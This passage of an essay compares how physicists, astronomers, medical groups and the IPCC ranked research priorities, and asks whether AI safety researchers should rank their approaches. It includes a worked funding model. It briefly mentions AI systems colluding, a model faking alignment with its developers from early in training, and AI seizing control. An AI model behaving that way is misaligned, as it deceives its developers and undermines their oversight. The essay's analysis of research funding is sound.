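The panel gave reasons for most of the projects it refused or delayed under the baseline. A Higgs factory in the United States would have needed a budget several times larger. Two proposals for dark matter detectors were attractive, but there was only enough money for one. A survey of galaxies had good scientific aims, but its cost estimate wasn't mature enough, so the panel supported only preparatory research. The panel judged that the scientific case for another proposal, to measure a subtle electrical property of particles, needed more work. Readers can therefore tell a weak idea from a good one that costs too much, which they can't do for the topics that disappeared from the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

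The right order can also depend on the budget, so someone who ranks projects without knowing the budget could easily get the order wrong. DUNE's second phase includes a stronger particle beam and a third detector. P5 would build the stronger beam first if money allowed, but under the tighter budget it put the detector first. It did so because either addition would eventually yield the same amount of data from the beam, but the detector could also observe things like exploding stars and was more likely to attract foreign partners.

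The panel members signed a letter saying that the programme "reflects the consensus of the panel". Evidently, about 30 people can endorse a ranking that rejects their colleagues' projects. Fifteen outside reviewers then commented on the draft, but their comments changed the presentation, not the recommendations. A standing advisory committee then approved the report. Four of its members worked for national laboratories and were not allowed to vote. But the panel that wrote the ranking included at least five laboratory employees, so the judges were far from fully separate from the interested parties.

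Physicists have a practical reason to accept a ranking. Slides from the National Academies' *Summary of the 2021-2022 US HEP Community Planning Exercise* list among the lessons learned that a "fiscally responsible plan" with widespread support is necessary for sustained funding. A physicist whose project came last might still prefer a ranking that Congress funds to a longer list that it ignores. No comparable funder of AI safety research has made its support conditional on researchers agreeing on a ranking.

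### What the physicists left unranked

P5 ranked buildings and machines much more strictly than lines of research. It recommended specific funding increases for theory, accelerator research, instruments and computing, which is allocating effort, the fifth level of prioritising. Under the tighter budget, it recommended reducing all of these proportionately and didn't say which should be cut first.

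The agencies also told P5 not to assess small projects one by one. P5 counted anything under $50 million as small and proposed a competitive fund for such projects. Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million across 21 areas of AI safety in 2025. By P5's standard, all of that spending would have been a single small project, and P5 would have left the choice of what to fund to a grant competition.

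This weakens the example as a model for AI safety. An approach such as interpretability is more like accelerator research than a telescope, because it has no completion date and can use a little money or a lot. P5 dealt with work of that kind without ranking it, just as the Singapore committees did. Two methods from medicine are closer models because they rank research questions.

### How patients and clinicians agree on ten questions

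The James Lind Alliance, a British initiative that began in 2004, helps patients, carers and clinicians agree on what medical research should investigate. Each of its partnerships covers one condition or area of care and starts with a steering group that includes all three groups.

The partnership first runs an open survey to find out what people would like research to answer, which can bring in thousands of replies. Staff remove replies outside the scope, merge similar ones into clear questions, and check existing reviews to make sure research hasn't already answered them. In a second survey, people choose the questions that matter most to them, which produces a shortlist of usually fewer than 30.

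The final step is a workshop for about 20 to 30 patients, carers and clinicians. They split into small groups, each with a neutral facilitator, and use cards to rank the questions. The facilitators combine the groups' rankings, mix up the groups and have them rank the questions again. Everyone then meets to decide the top ten.

Several features make this easier than ranking safety approaches. Participants don't have to call the eleventh question a waste of money, and the Alliance also publishes the rest of the shortlist. Researchers who don't treat patients normally have no vote, so few participants are ranking work that their own jobs depend on. Participants still disagree, since a patient may care most about fatigue and a surgeon about complications. They settle on an order in a day, even without a budget, because the procedure requires them to choose only ten questions.

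### Scoring 205 questions about newborn health

The CHNRI method, named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative, scores research questions without needing a meeting. The organisers define the goal and the criteria, and invite experts to propose research questions. Working alone, experts then answer simple questions about each item on the combined list, such as whether a study could realistically answer it and whether the result would reach the people who need it. A yes counts as 1, a no as 0 and "undecided" as 0.5, and experts can leave a blank where they don't know enough. The average gives each research question a score between 0 and 100%.

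Yoshida, Martines, Lawn and colleagues used this method in *Setting Research Priorities to Improve Global Newborn Health and Prevent Stillbirths by 2025* (2016). They approached the 200 most productive researchers in the field and 400 experts who ran health programmes. Of these 600 people, 132 proposed questions. The organisers condensed the proposals into 205 questions, which 91 people scored.

Nine of the top ten questions were about getting known treatments to more babies, for example by simplifying how health workers learn to resuscitate a newborn. Questions about new drugs and devices ranked lower. This order may well be right, since many newborns die for want of treatments that already exist. But the criteria also favour questions about known treatments, because such studies are easier to carry out and their results are easier to apply. A safety ranking with similar criteria would probably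 put monitoring above the theory of deep learning, as the 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues did. Yoshida and colleagues partly addressed this problem by also publishing separate top tens for improving existing treatments and for discovering new ones.

The method shares some of the AI survey's weaknesses. Only 15% of those invited scored the questions, compared with about 10% in the AI survey, and people could give high marks to everything. But it does show that a group about as large as the Singapore conference can produce a complete ranking, as long as the ranking is calculated from people's scores and not taken from a text that everyone edits.

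### Telling a field to do less

Astro2020 recommends against continuing one mission, stating that "NASA should end SOFIA operations by 2023". SOFIA was an infrared telescope that flew in a converted Boeing 747. The National Academies found that it cost NASA $86 million a year, about as much as the Hubble and Chandra space telescopes, but that its observations had led to only 178 papers in six years. Hubble produced more than 900 in its first six years and Chandra more than 1,800. SOFIA could directly address only three of the survey's 30 priority questions, and the committee saw no way for it to become productive enough to justify its cost.

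NASA already planned to close SOFIA when the committee recommended it, but Congress had restored the telescope's funding after three earlier attempts. Asked about the plan in 2022, Paul Hertz of NASA told a meeting that the survey's recommendation was the difference this time, SpaceNews reported. NASA and its German partner accepted the recommendation. A sponsor may therefore want outside experts to recommend against a project on its behalf, which gives the experts a reason to speak and some protection when they do.

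Decadal surveys don't usually comment on individual missions in operation. NASA compares those missions in a separate review every three years, which can recommend ending them. A similar NSF review in 2011–12 recommended withdrawing from several facilities, and the withdrawals NSF carried out saved about $15 million a year. A regular review makes criticism less personal because every mission team has to defend its budget and no one has to volunteer to criticize a colleague's.

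Telescopes are also comparatively easy to judge by their papers and running costs, so the SOFIA committee could compare them on the same measures. Interpretability has no equally simple record, since a paper may describe a method that nobody can use. A critic of machine unlearning would need to estimate what the same researchers might have achieved elsewhere.

In 2012 the ABIM Foundation, a US medical non-profit, launched Choosing Wisely, a campaign in which each participating medical society lists five tests or treatments in its own field that doctors and patients should question. By early 2014, dozens of societies, representing many thousands of doctors, had agreed to take part.

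However, the societies generally named other specialties' services as low in value, according to *Choosing Wisely — The Politics and Economics of Labeling Low-Value Services* (Morden, Colla and colleagues, 2014), which examined the early lists. The American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, for instance, advised against a dietary supplement for arthritic knees but listed no major operation, although such operations earn its members much of their income and their use varies widely between regions.

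One exception was the American Gastroenterological Association, which advised against repeating a colonoscopy within ten years of a clear result for people at average risk, even though its members make money from colonoscopies. Some of the other choices may reflect expertise rather than self-interest, because specialists see the scans that other doctors order and may know exactly when they are pointless. But if self-interest played no role, we would expect surgeons to name unnecessary surgery more often.

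Choosing Wisely could publish criticism of other people's services because each society controlled its own list. Radiologists had no vote on what family doctors said about scans. At a conference where everyone works on one text, any approach that someone wants to criticise is another contributor's. The analogy suggests that a Singapore-style group could get more negative recommendations by publishing separate lists from its interpretability researchers, its evaluators and so on. It also suggests that these lists would mostly criticise other groups' approaches. Self-criticism like Google DeepMind's of sparse autoencoders, a tool on which its own team had spent much of a year, would be unusual.

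### When every line needs approval

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) combines wide participation with something close to a veto. Scientists write its long reports, but delegates from its member governments approve each summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The scientists attend and can reject wording that conflicts with the underlying report.

Line-by-line approval sometimes removes comparisons. At a meeting in Berlin in 2014, governments removed figures showing emissions for countries grouped by income from a summary. The figures stayed in the underlying report, which doesn't need this approval. The scientists were evidently willing to publish the comparison, but some governments weren't. We would expect this if vetoes keep comparisons out of joint documents.

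The best-known criticism, made by Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), is about uncertainty. They argued that the pursuit of agreement had led the IPCC to play down possibilities that its models handled badly. Their main example was the 2007 report's projection that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets, because scientists didn't understand the process well enough to model it. Oppenheimer and his colleagues wanted the IPCC to give more space to disagreement among experts and to unlikely but severe outcomes.

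Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired that part of the report, and four other contributors replied in *A Closer Look at the IPCC Report* (2008) that the summary had explained what the range excluded and had said that larger rises were possible. This is a fair defence of the text, but a weaker answer to the complaint that many readers remember a range and forget its caveats. Governments were not solely to blame, because the scientists' own chapter had already left the acceleration out of the range, so consensus among experts can narrow a message before anyone with political interests sees it.

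The IPCC is a poor test of whether the need for sign-on prevents ranking, because its job is to inform policy without prescribing it. Governments have since approved a comparison that is more useful to a funder than anything in the Singapore editions. The 2022 summary on cutting emissions includes a chart of several dozen options, such as solar power, nuclear power and protecting forests, with estimates of how much each could reduce emissions by 2030 and at what cost. The chart doesn't rank the options, but it shows that solar and wind offer large and often cheap reductions. Delegates from oil-exporting countries approved it too, perhaps because it was hard to object to estimates that scientists had assembled from published studies in a common unit. AI safety has no equivalent of a tonne of carbon dioxide, and this may hold back comparison as much as the number of signatures does.

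### Which conditions went with ranking?

The table compares the four exercises that produced an order or tiers with the Singapore process.

| Condition | Astro2020 | P5 | James Lind Alliance | CHNRI newborn exercise | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | Yes, from agency forecasts | Yes, two imposed | No, but only ten places | No | No |
| Someone asks for an order | Yes, in writing | Yes, in writing | Yes | Yes | Partly; the organisers spoke of prioritising |
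| Small group decides after wide input | 20 people | About 30 people | 20 to 30 people | No, a formula decides | Yes, committees of 8 and then 14 |
| Anonymous scores | Online votes, not known to be anonymous | None known | In the surveys, not at the workshop | Separate scoring by each expert | None known |
| Recorded dissent | None known | None; the panel reports consensus | None; the workshop seeks agreement | Differences show up in the scores | One sentence in 2026 |

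Of these features, only a request to rank is present in all four cases, and it is also the easiest to supply. The Singapore organisers said they wanted to set priorities, but they didn't ask for tiers, a top ten or a list of what to drop. NSF's message about its physics projects suggests that committees pay attention to exactly what they are asked for.

The clearest refusals came under a fixed budget, because P5 could say there was money for only one dark matter detector. But the medical exercises ranked priorities without a fixed budget. Limiting the number of places on the list can have some of the same effect, and conference organisers can set that limit for free.

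The Singapore process already had small committees making the decisions. They were smaller than P5 and drew on a wide range of participants, much as P5 drew on its town halls. This counts against the idea that a hundred people had to agree on every comparison. However, P5's members signed for themselves, and nobody who came to a town hall became a contributor to the ranking. The Singapore documents name more than 100 participants and present their points of broad consensus. If committee members had ranked unlearning last, the ranking would have appeared with the names of people who had never agreed to it. They could have avoided this by publishing a ranking under their own names and thanking the other participants for their advice.

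The evidence for anonymous scores is mixed. Anonymous scoring made it possible to combine the views of 91 newborn health experts, but the James Lind Alliance settles its final ranking through face-to-face debate. Anonymity probably matters more for AI safety researchers than for patients and surgeons, because the researchers are more likely to need one another's goodwill afterwards.

Groups don't seem to need to record dissent in order to rank. P5 produced the most detailed ranking of the four and reported no dissent. The IPCC's rules allow governments to have differing views recorded, but its summaries still don't rank. Recording dissent might make it easier for a divided group to publish a ranking, but these cases don't show that it does.

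All four exercises also took some care over who judged. The James Lind Alliance keeps most researchers from voting, Astro2020 avoided using advocates as judges, and the newborn exercise asked more programme experts than researchers. P5 was the least strict, though the committee that approved its report excluded some members with a stake in the outcome. At the Singapore meeting, many participants worked on the approaches under discussion, and no published account mentions recusals.

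### Where the comparison breaks down

Large telescopes compete for one budget, so if NASA builds one, the others have to wait. Money for AI safety comes from companies, charities and several governments, none of which has to follow a common plan. Cutting interpretability at one company wouldn't free money for formal verification at a university. With no shared budget to divide, a ranking would cause some embarrassment to researchers whose approaches ranked low, without necessarily benefiting anyone else.

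A telescope also has to be built more or less whole to be useful, so a committee has to choose between proposals. A funder of AI safety research can split its money evenly among ten approaches and get something from most of them, which makes it easier to put off the choice.

P5 also advised one country's government. Its members included physicists from Japan, Germany and Britain, but they didn't have to protect relations between rival powers, as the Singapore committees at least partly did.

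These differences explain why nobody has forced AI safety researchers to rank, but they don't prevent researchers from ranking voluntarily. The budgets in the physics exercises were partly hypothetical. The National Academies planned around the most optimistic version of a NASA forecast that ran to 2040. A committee could similarly ask how it would spend an extra $100 million on AI safety over five years. The newborn health exercise had neither a shared budget nor a government to advise, yet its 91 experts scored 205 questions. The 2025 Singapore conference had more people and fewer than a third as many topics.

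## Would a ranking be better than a list?

A rough ranking would probably help funders more than a list would, provided that its authors are open about how unsure they are and funders follow it loosely. But a wrong ranking presented with confidence can waste more money than a list.

### The case for a list

The main benefits of the Singapore Consensus are a shared vocabulary and a show of agreement between rival countries, and both depend on people continuing to take part. A laboratory whose main field came last in a ranking might not send anyone to the next conference.

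A list also protects unfashionable work. A student applying for funding to work on formal verification can cite a list that includes her field and is signed by a hundred people. If the signatories had ranked her field last, a reviewer could cite the ranking to turn her down.

Turning down a researcher because her approach ranks low might be a mistake even if the ranking is right. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) argued that a scientific community sometimes needs variety even when everyone could reasonably agree which theory is better. Suppose the most promising method for finding the structure of DNA had a 70% chance of working. If every chemist had chosen it, there would have been a 30% chance that nobody found the structure. Moving a few of them to a second method could have lowered that risk.

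*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that automatically giving low priority to projects that don't use safety engineering methods would probably make outcomes less safe, partly because traditional engineering has no equivalent of harms from autonomous AI agents. This is a good objection to ranking research by discipline, but a group could avoid the problem by comparing projects on their merits.

Publishing a list can also be more honest than publishing a ranking when the evidence is thin. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether experts can tell which research ideas will work. For each of 45 pairs of ideas from published papers on language models, they asked five researchers to predict which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks. The majority was right only 48.9% of the time. Individual experts agreed with their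 group's majority 75% of the time, but random votes would have produced about 69% agreement, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could still be above 60%. An AI system that Wen and colleagues trained on earlier papers was right on 64.4% of the same pairs and 77% of a larger set, so the results were also somewhat predictable. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports similar accuracy from a much smaller model. But these systems learn from benchmarks, which provide a right answer, and safety research often has no such answer. When Baig and colleagues had AI models choose between safety proposals, the best model matched the researchers' preferences only 60% of the time.

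More data may not settle the order either. *Keep it complex* (Stirling, 2010) summarised 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies, a subject with far better data than AI safety. Many of the studies reported little or no uncertainty, but their results differed so much that together they could justify almost any ranking. A government that read only one of them would have been overconfident in its choice.

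### The case for a ranking

The 2025 Singapore Consensus lists at least 57 topics. A funder with money for only three could choose them in more than 29,000 ways and cite the document in support of any of these choices. A list like this can't help the funder choose or help anyone else criticise the choice afterwards.

A list also provides no way for a weak approach to lose its endorsement. If poor results lead only to a call for more research, as they often do in the Singapore editions, the approach can stay on the list for as long as anyone works on it.

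Funders still have to divide their money, and without a ranking they will use other cues. O'Brien and colleagues warn that funders and newcomers may turn to the most visible laboratories or the dominant style of research, which could crowd out better work that gets less publicity. Existing funding also influences where new money goes, because a field with many researchers produces many grant applications. We should therefore judge a ranking by comparing it with how funders divide money now.

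*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that AI researchers should be pluralistic by default and could spread computing resources more evenly among goals and approaches. Even this pluralist proposal requires more than a list of worthwhile topics, because someone has to work out which approaches have too many resources and take some away.

### An example with four approaches

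Suppose there are four approaches, A, B, C and D, with true weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The return on each is its weight times the natural logarithm of the effort spent on it. Each doubling of effort on an approach therefore adds the same amount, so going from $10 million to $20 million adds as much as going from $1 million to $2 million.

Logarithmic returns are a reasonable guess for research. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) cites supporting data from areas including drug approvals and the history of research, and also gives a theoretical reason. Suppose a field has about as many problems that cost $1–10 million to solve as problems that cost $10–100 million, and the harder ones are no more valuable. If researchers solve the easier ones first, each tenfold increase in spending yields roughly the same benefit. The pattern may not hold near the beginning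 or end of a field, or if one discovery matters far more than the rest.

In the best split, the last dollar again achieves the same amount in each approach. With logarithmic returns, that amount is the approach's weight divided by its funding, so funding should be proportional to the weights. With $100 million, A should get $50 million, B $30 million, C $15 million and D $5 million.

An equal split gives each approach $25 million. Compared with the best split, the returns change as follows:

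- A: 0.50 × ln(25/50) = −0.347
- B: 0.30 × ln(25/30) = −0.055
- C: 0.15 × ln(25/15) = +0.077
- D: 0.05 × ln(25/5) = +0.080

The total change is about −0.244. Because the weights add up to 1, shrinking the whole budget to a fraction f changes the total return by ln f. The loss of 0.244 is therefore equivalent to shrinking the budget to e^−0.244, or about 78%, of its original size. A split that reverses the weights loses 1.140, which is equivalent to shrinking the budget to about 32%.

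| How funders split $100 million (A / B / C / D) | Does as well as the best split of |
|---|---|
| Best split: 50 / 30 / 15 / 5 | $100 million |
| A and B swapped: 30 / 50 / 15 / 5 | $90 million |
| Equal split: 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | $78 million |
| A and C swapped: 15 / 30 / 50 / 5 | $66 million |
| Reversed: 5 / 15 / 30 / 50 | $32 million |

Funders effectively waste $22 million if they read a list as a call for equal shares, and $68 million if they follow a reversed ranking. A ranking can contain a small error, such as swapping the top two approaches, and still be better than equal shares. But only five of the 24 possible orders are better, and none of those five puts an approach more than one place from where it belongs.

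Funders who ranked approaches at random would achieve as much, on average, as $57 million split in the best way. Suppose a committee sometimes finds the right order and otherwise produces a random one. Following its ranking is then better than giving each approach an equal share if the committee is right more than about 56% of the time. If its wrong rankings exactly reverse the right order, it has to be right about 79% of the time.

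The $57 million figure also makes lists look worse. If current spending is just as uneven and follows fashions unrelated to merit, a list that leaves that spending unchanged will do about as badly as a random ranking.

Funders can also follow a ranking partway. Suppose they think it has a 70% chance of being right and a 30% chance of being backwards. They should then average the weights for the two cases using those probabilities, which for A gives 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.365. The resulting split of 36.5 / 25.5 / 19.5 / 18.5 does as well as an ideally split $90 million if the ranking is right, and as well as an ideally split $64 million if it is backwards. On average, this is better than following the ranking fully or ignoring it.

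### What the example leaves out

Under this formula, giving an approach no effort is infinitely bad, so the example can't show when funders should drop one. It can if the return is instead the weight times ln(1 + effort). D should then get nothing until A, B and C have received 9, 5 and 2 units of effort, at which point another unit would be about as useful on any of the four.

The example also assumes that the returns add up, but some approaches may be worth much more in combination. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven safety techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as AI systems colluding with one another. By their assessment, debate ties for last place because it clearly withstands only one condition, early deception, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals from early in training. Representation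 engineering, which finds and changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, withstands five conditions but not early deception. Together, the two techniques cover every condition except the risk that a model will apply its safety training in dangerous ways in new situations.

A funder who ranked the techniques separately might therefore drop debate, even though it works in one of the situations where a much stronger technique fails. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and nobody has shown that the two techniques work together in practice. But in any defence in depth, a fairly unreliable safeguard can deserve more research than a better one if it fails in different circumstances from the safeguards already in use.

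Money in the example also moves freely between approaches, but researchers have specialised skills. If changing fields makes a researcher half as productive, the move helps only if a fully trained person would do more than twice as much good in the new field as in the old one.

Finally, all four weights are positive, but some safety research may do harm. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, argue that whether research is harmful can depend on the danger people have in mind. For example, getting models to make fewer false statements helps someone concerned about misinformation, but it also makes the models more competent, which may worry someone who fears that AI systems will seize control. Jha and colleagues don't show how often such conflicts occur, and they suggest measuring this. If an approach is harmful, equal shares of funding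 are no longer a safe default, because part of the money makes things worse.

### When everyone follows the same mistake

When funders make different mistakes, those mistakes partly cancel out. If many funders each used their own random order in the example, their combined spending would come close to equal shares and do as well as the best split of $78 million. If they all used the same random order, they would do only as well, on average, as the best split of $57 million. A ranking signed by a hundred prestigious people could lead funders to make the same mistake instead of different ones.

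In a well-known example from medicine, an influential 1954 study convinced researchers that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach, and most of them came to blame peptic ulcers on acid. The study was flawed, but the idea that bacteria cause ulcers regained support only after Robin Warren and Barry Marshall's work in the early 1980s. In computer simulations by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, groups of scientists who shared results with fewer colleagues were more likely to settle on the better theory, though they took longer.

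Ulcer researchers followed one another even though no committee had ranked the causes of ulcers, and AI safety researchers can do the same without an official ranking. A published ranking is at least easier to challenge than an informal trend, because it gives critics specific claims to dispute and someone has to defend them.

Decision theorists studying similar problems recommend putting most effort into whatever looks best and a small share into testing the alternatives. Funders could allocate 80% or 90% of their money according to a ranking and reserve the rest for approaches near the bottom. This would also keep a few specialists in each field, which matters because a field is hard to restart once they have all left.

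### Between a list and a ranking

Tiers are easier to get right than a full order. In the example, a committee might know only that A and B belong above C and D. If funders then gave each upper-tier approach twice as much as each lower-tier one, they would achieve as much as they could with $91 million split in the best way. That figure would fall to $82 million if the committee put B and C in the wrong tiers, and to $60 million if it reversed the tiers.

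Experts also agree more about large differences. For proposals that addressed different research questions, Baig and colleagues found that other researchers' scores matched a strongly confident researcher's preference 64% of the time. This rose to 79% when that researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Most arguments over tiers would probably concern approaches near a boundary, and a committee could put those in a middle tier.

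Separate rankings for different dangers would deal with another source of disagreement. The 2026 Singapore writers already sorted their advice to policymakers by danger, so they would only have had to add an order or tiers within each area. A funder could then combine the rankings according to how much she cares about each danger. If an approach has a weight of 0.50 for one danger and 0.05 for another, and she cares 60% about the first and 40% about the second, its overall weight is 0.32. Some approaches may do well in several rankings. Jha and colleagues suggest that filtering training data and having outsiders evaluate models could help with both social harms and AI takeover.

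In 1999 Stirling and his colleagues had science advisers score policy options for genetically modified crops, then mapped how the rankings changed with each adviser's assumptions. Civil servants told Stirling the results would be "absolutely no use", but the responsible minister welcomed them. She could see which assumptions led to which choice, although she still had to decide which assumptions to accept.

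A group could also publish the full spread of its members' scores. Suppose everyone gives one approach a 3 out of 5, while half give another a 5 and half give it a 1. Both average 3, but the second may be a better choice for a funder who can run a cheap trial first. If the trial shows which half is right, she can keep the second approach if it is worth 5 and otherwise switch to the first, which gives her an average of 4.

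A group can publish its disagreements and still work together. Stirling points out that the Bank of England's committee on interest rates publishes its members' differing recommendations and their reasons. He also took part in a 2003 British review of genetically modified crops, and says that reporting differing views helped supporters and critics cooperate because neither side had to lose. But he advocates this method, and the review's minutes also recorded covert attempts to damage his career.

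Finally, a group could agree in advance on conditions for dropping an approach. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that safeguards against future problems may turn out to be infeasible or unnecessary. For example, the group could agree that funders should start no new projects on an approach if, by the end of 2028, teams using it haven't found more planted flaws in test models than teams without it. Supporters and sceptics could both sign this, because each side expects the results to prove it right. A hundred people may therefore accept such a condition more readily than an immediate negative recommendation.

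The ulcer case shows the danger of applying such conditions too strictly. The flawed 1954 study would probably have met any sensible condition for giving up on bacteria. A group that sets a condition for dropping an approach should also say what evidence would revive it, and leave enough money for someone to look for that evidence.
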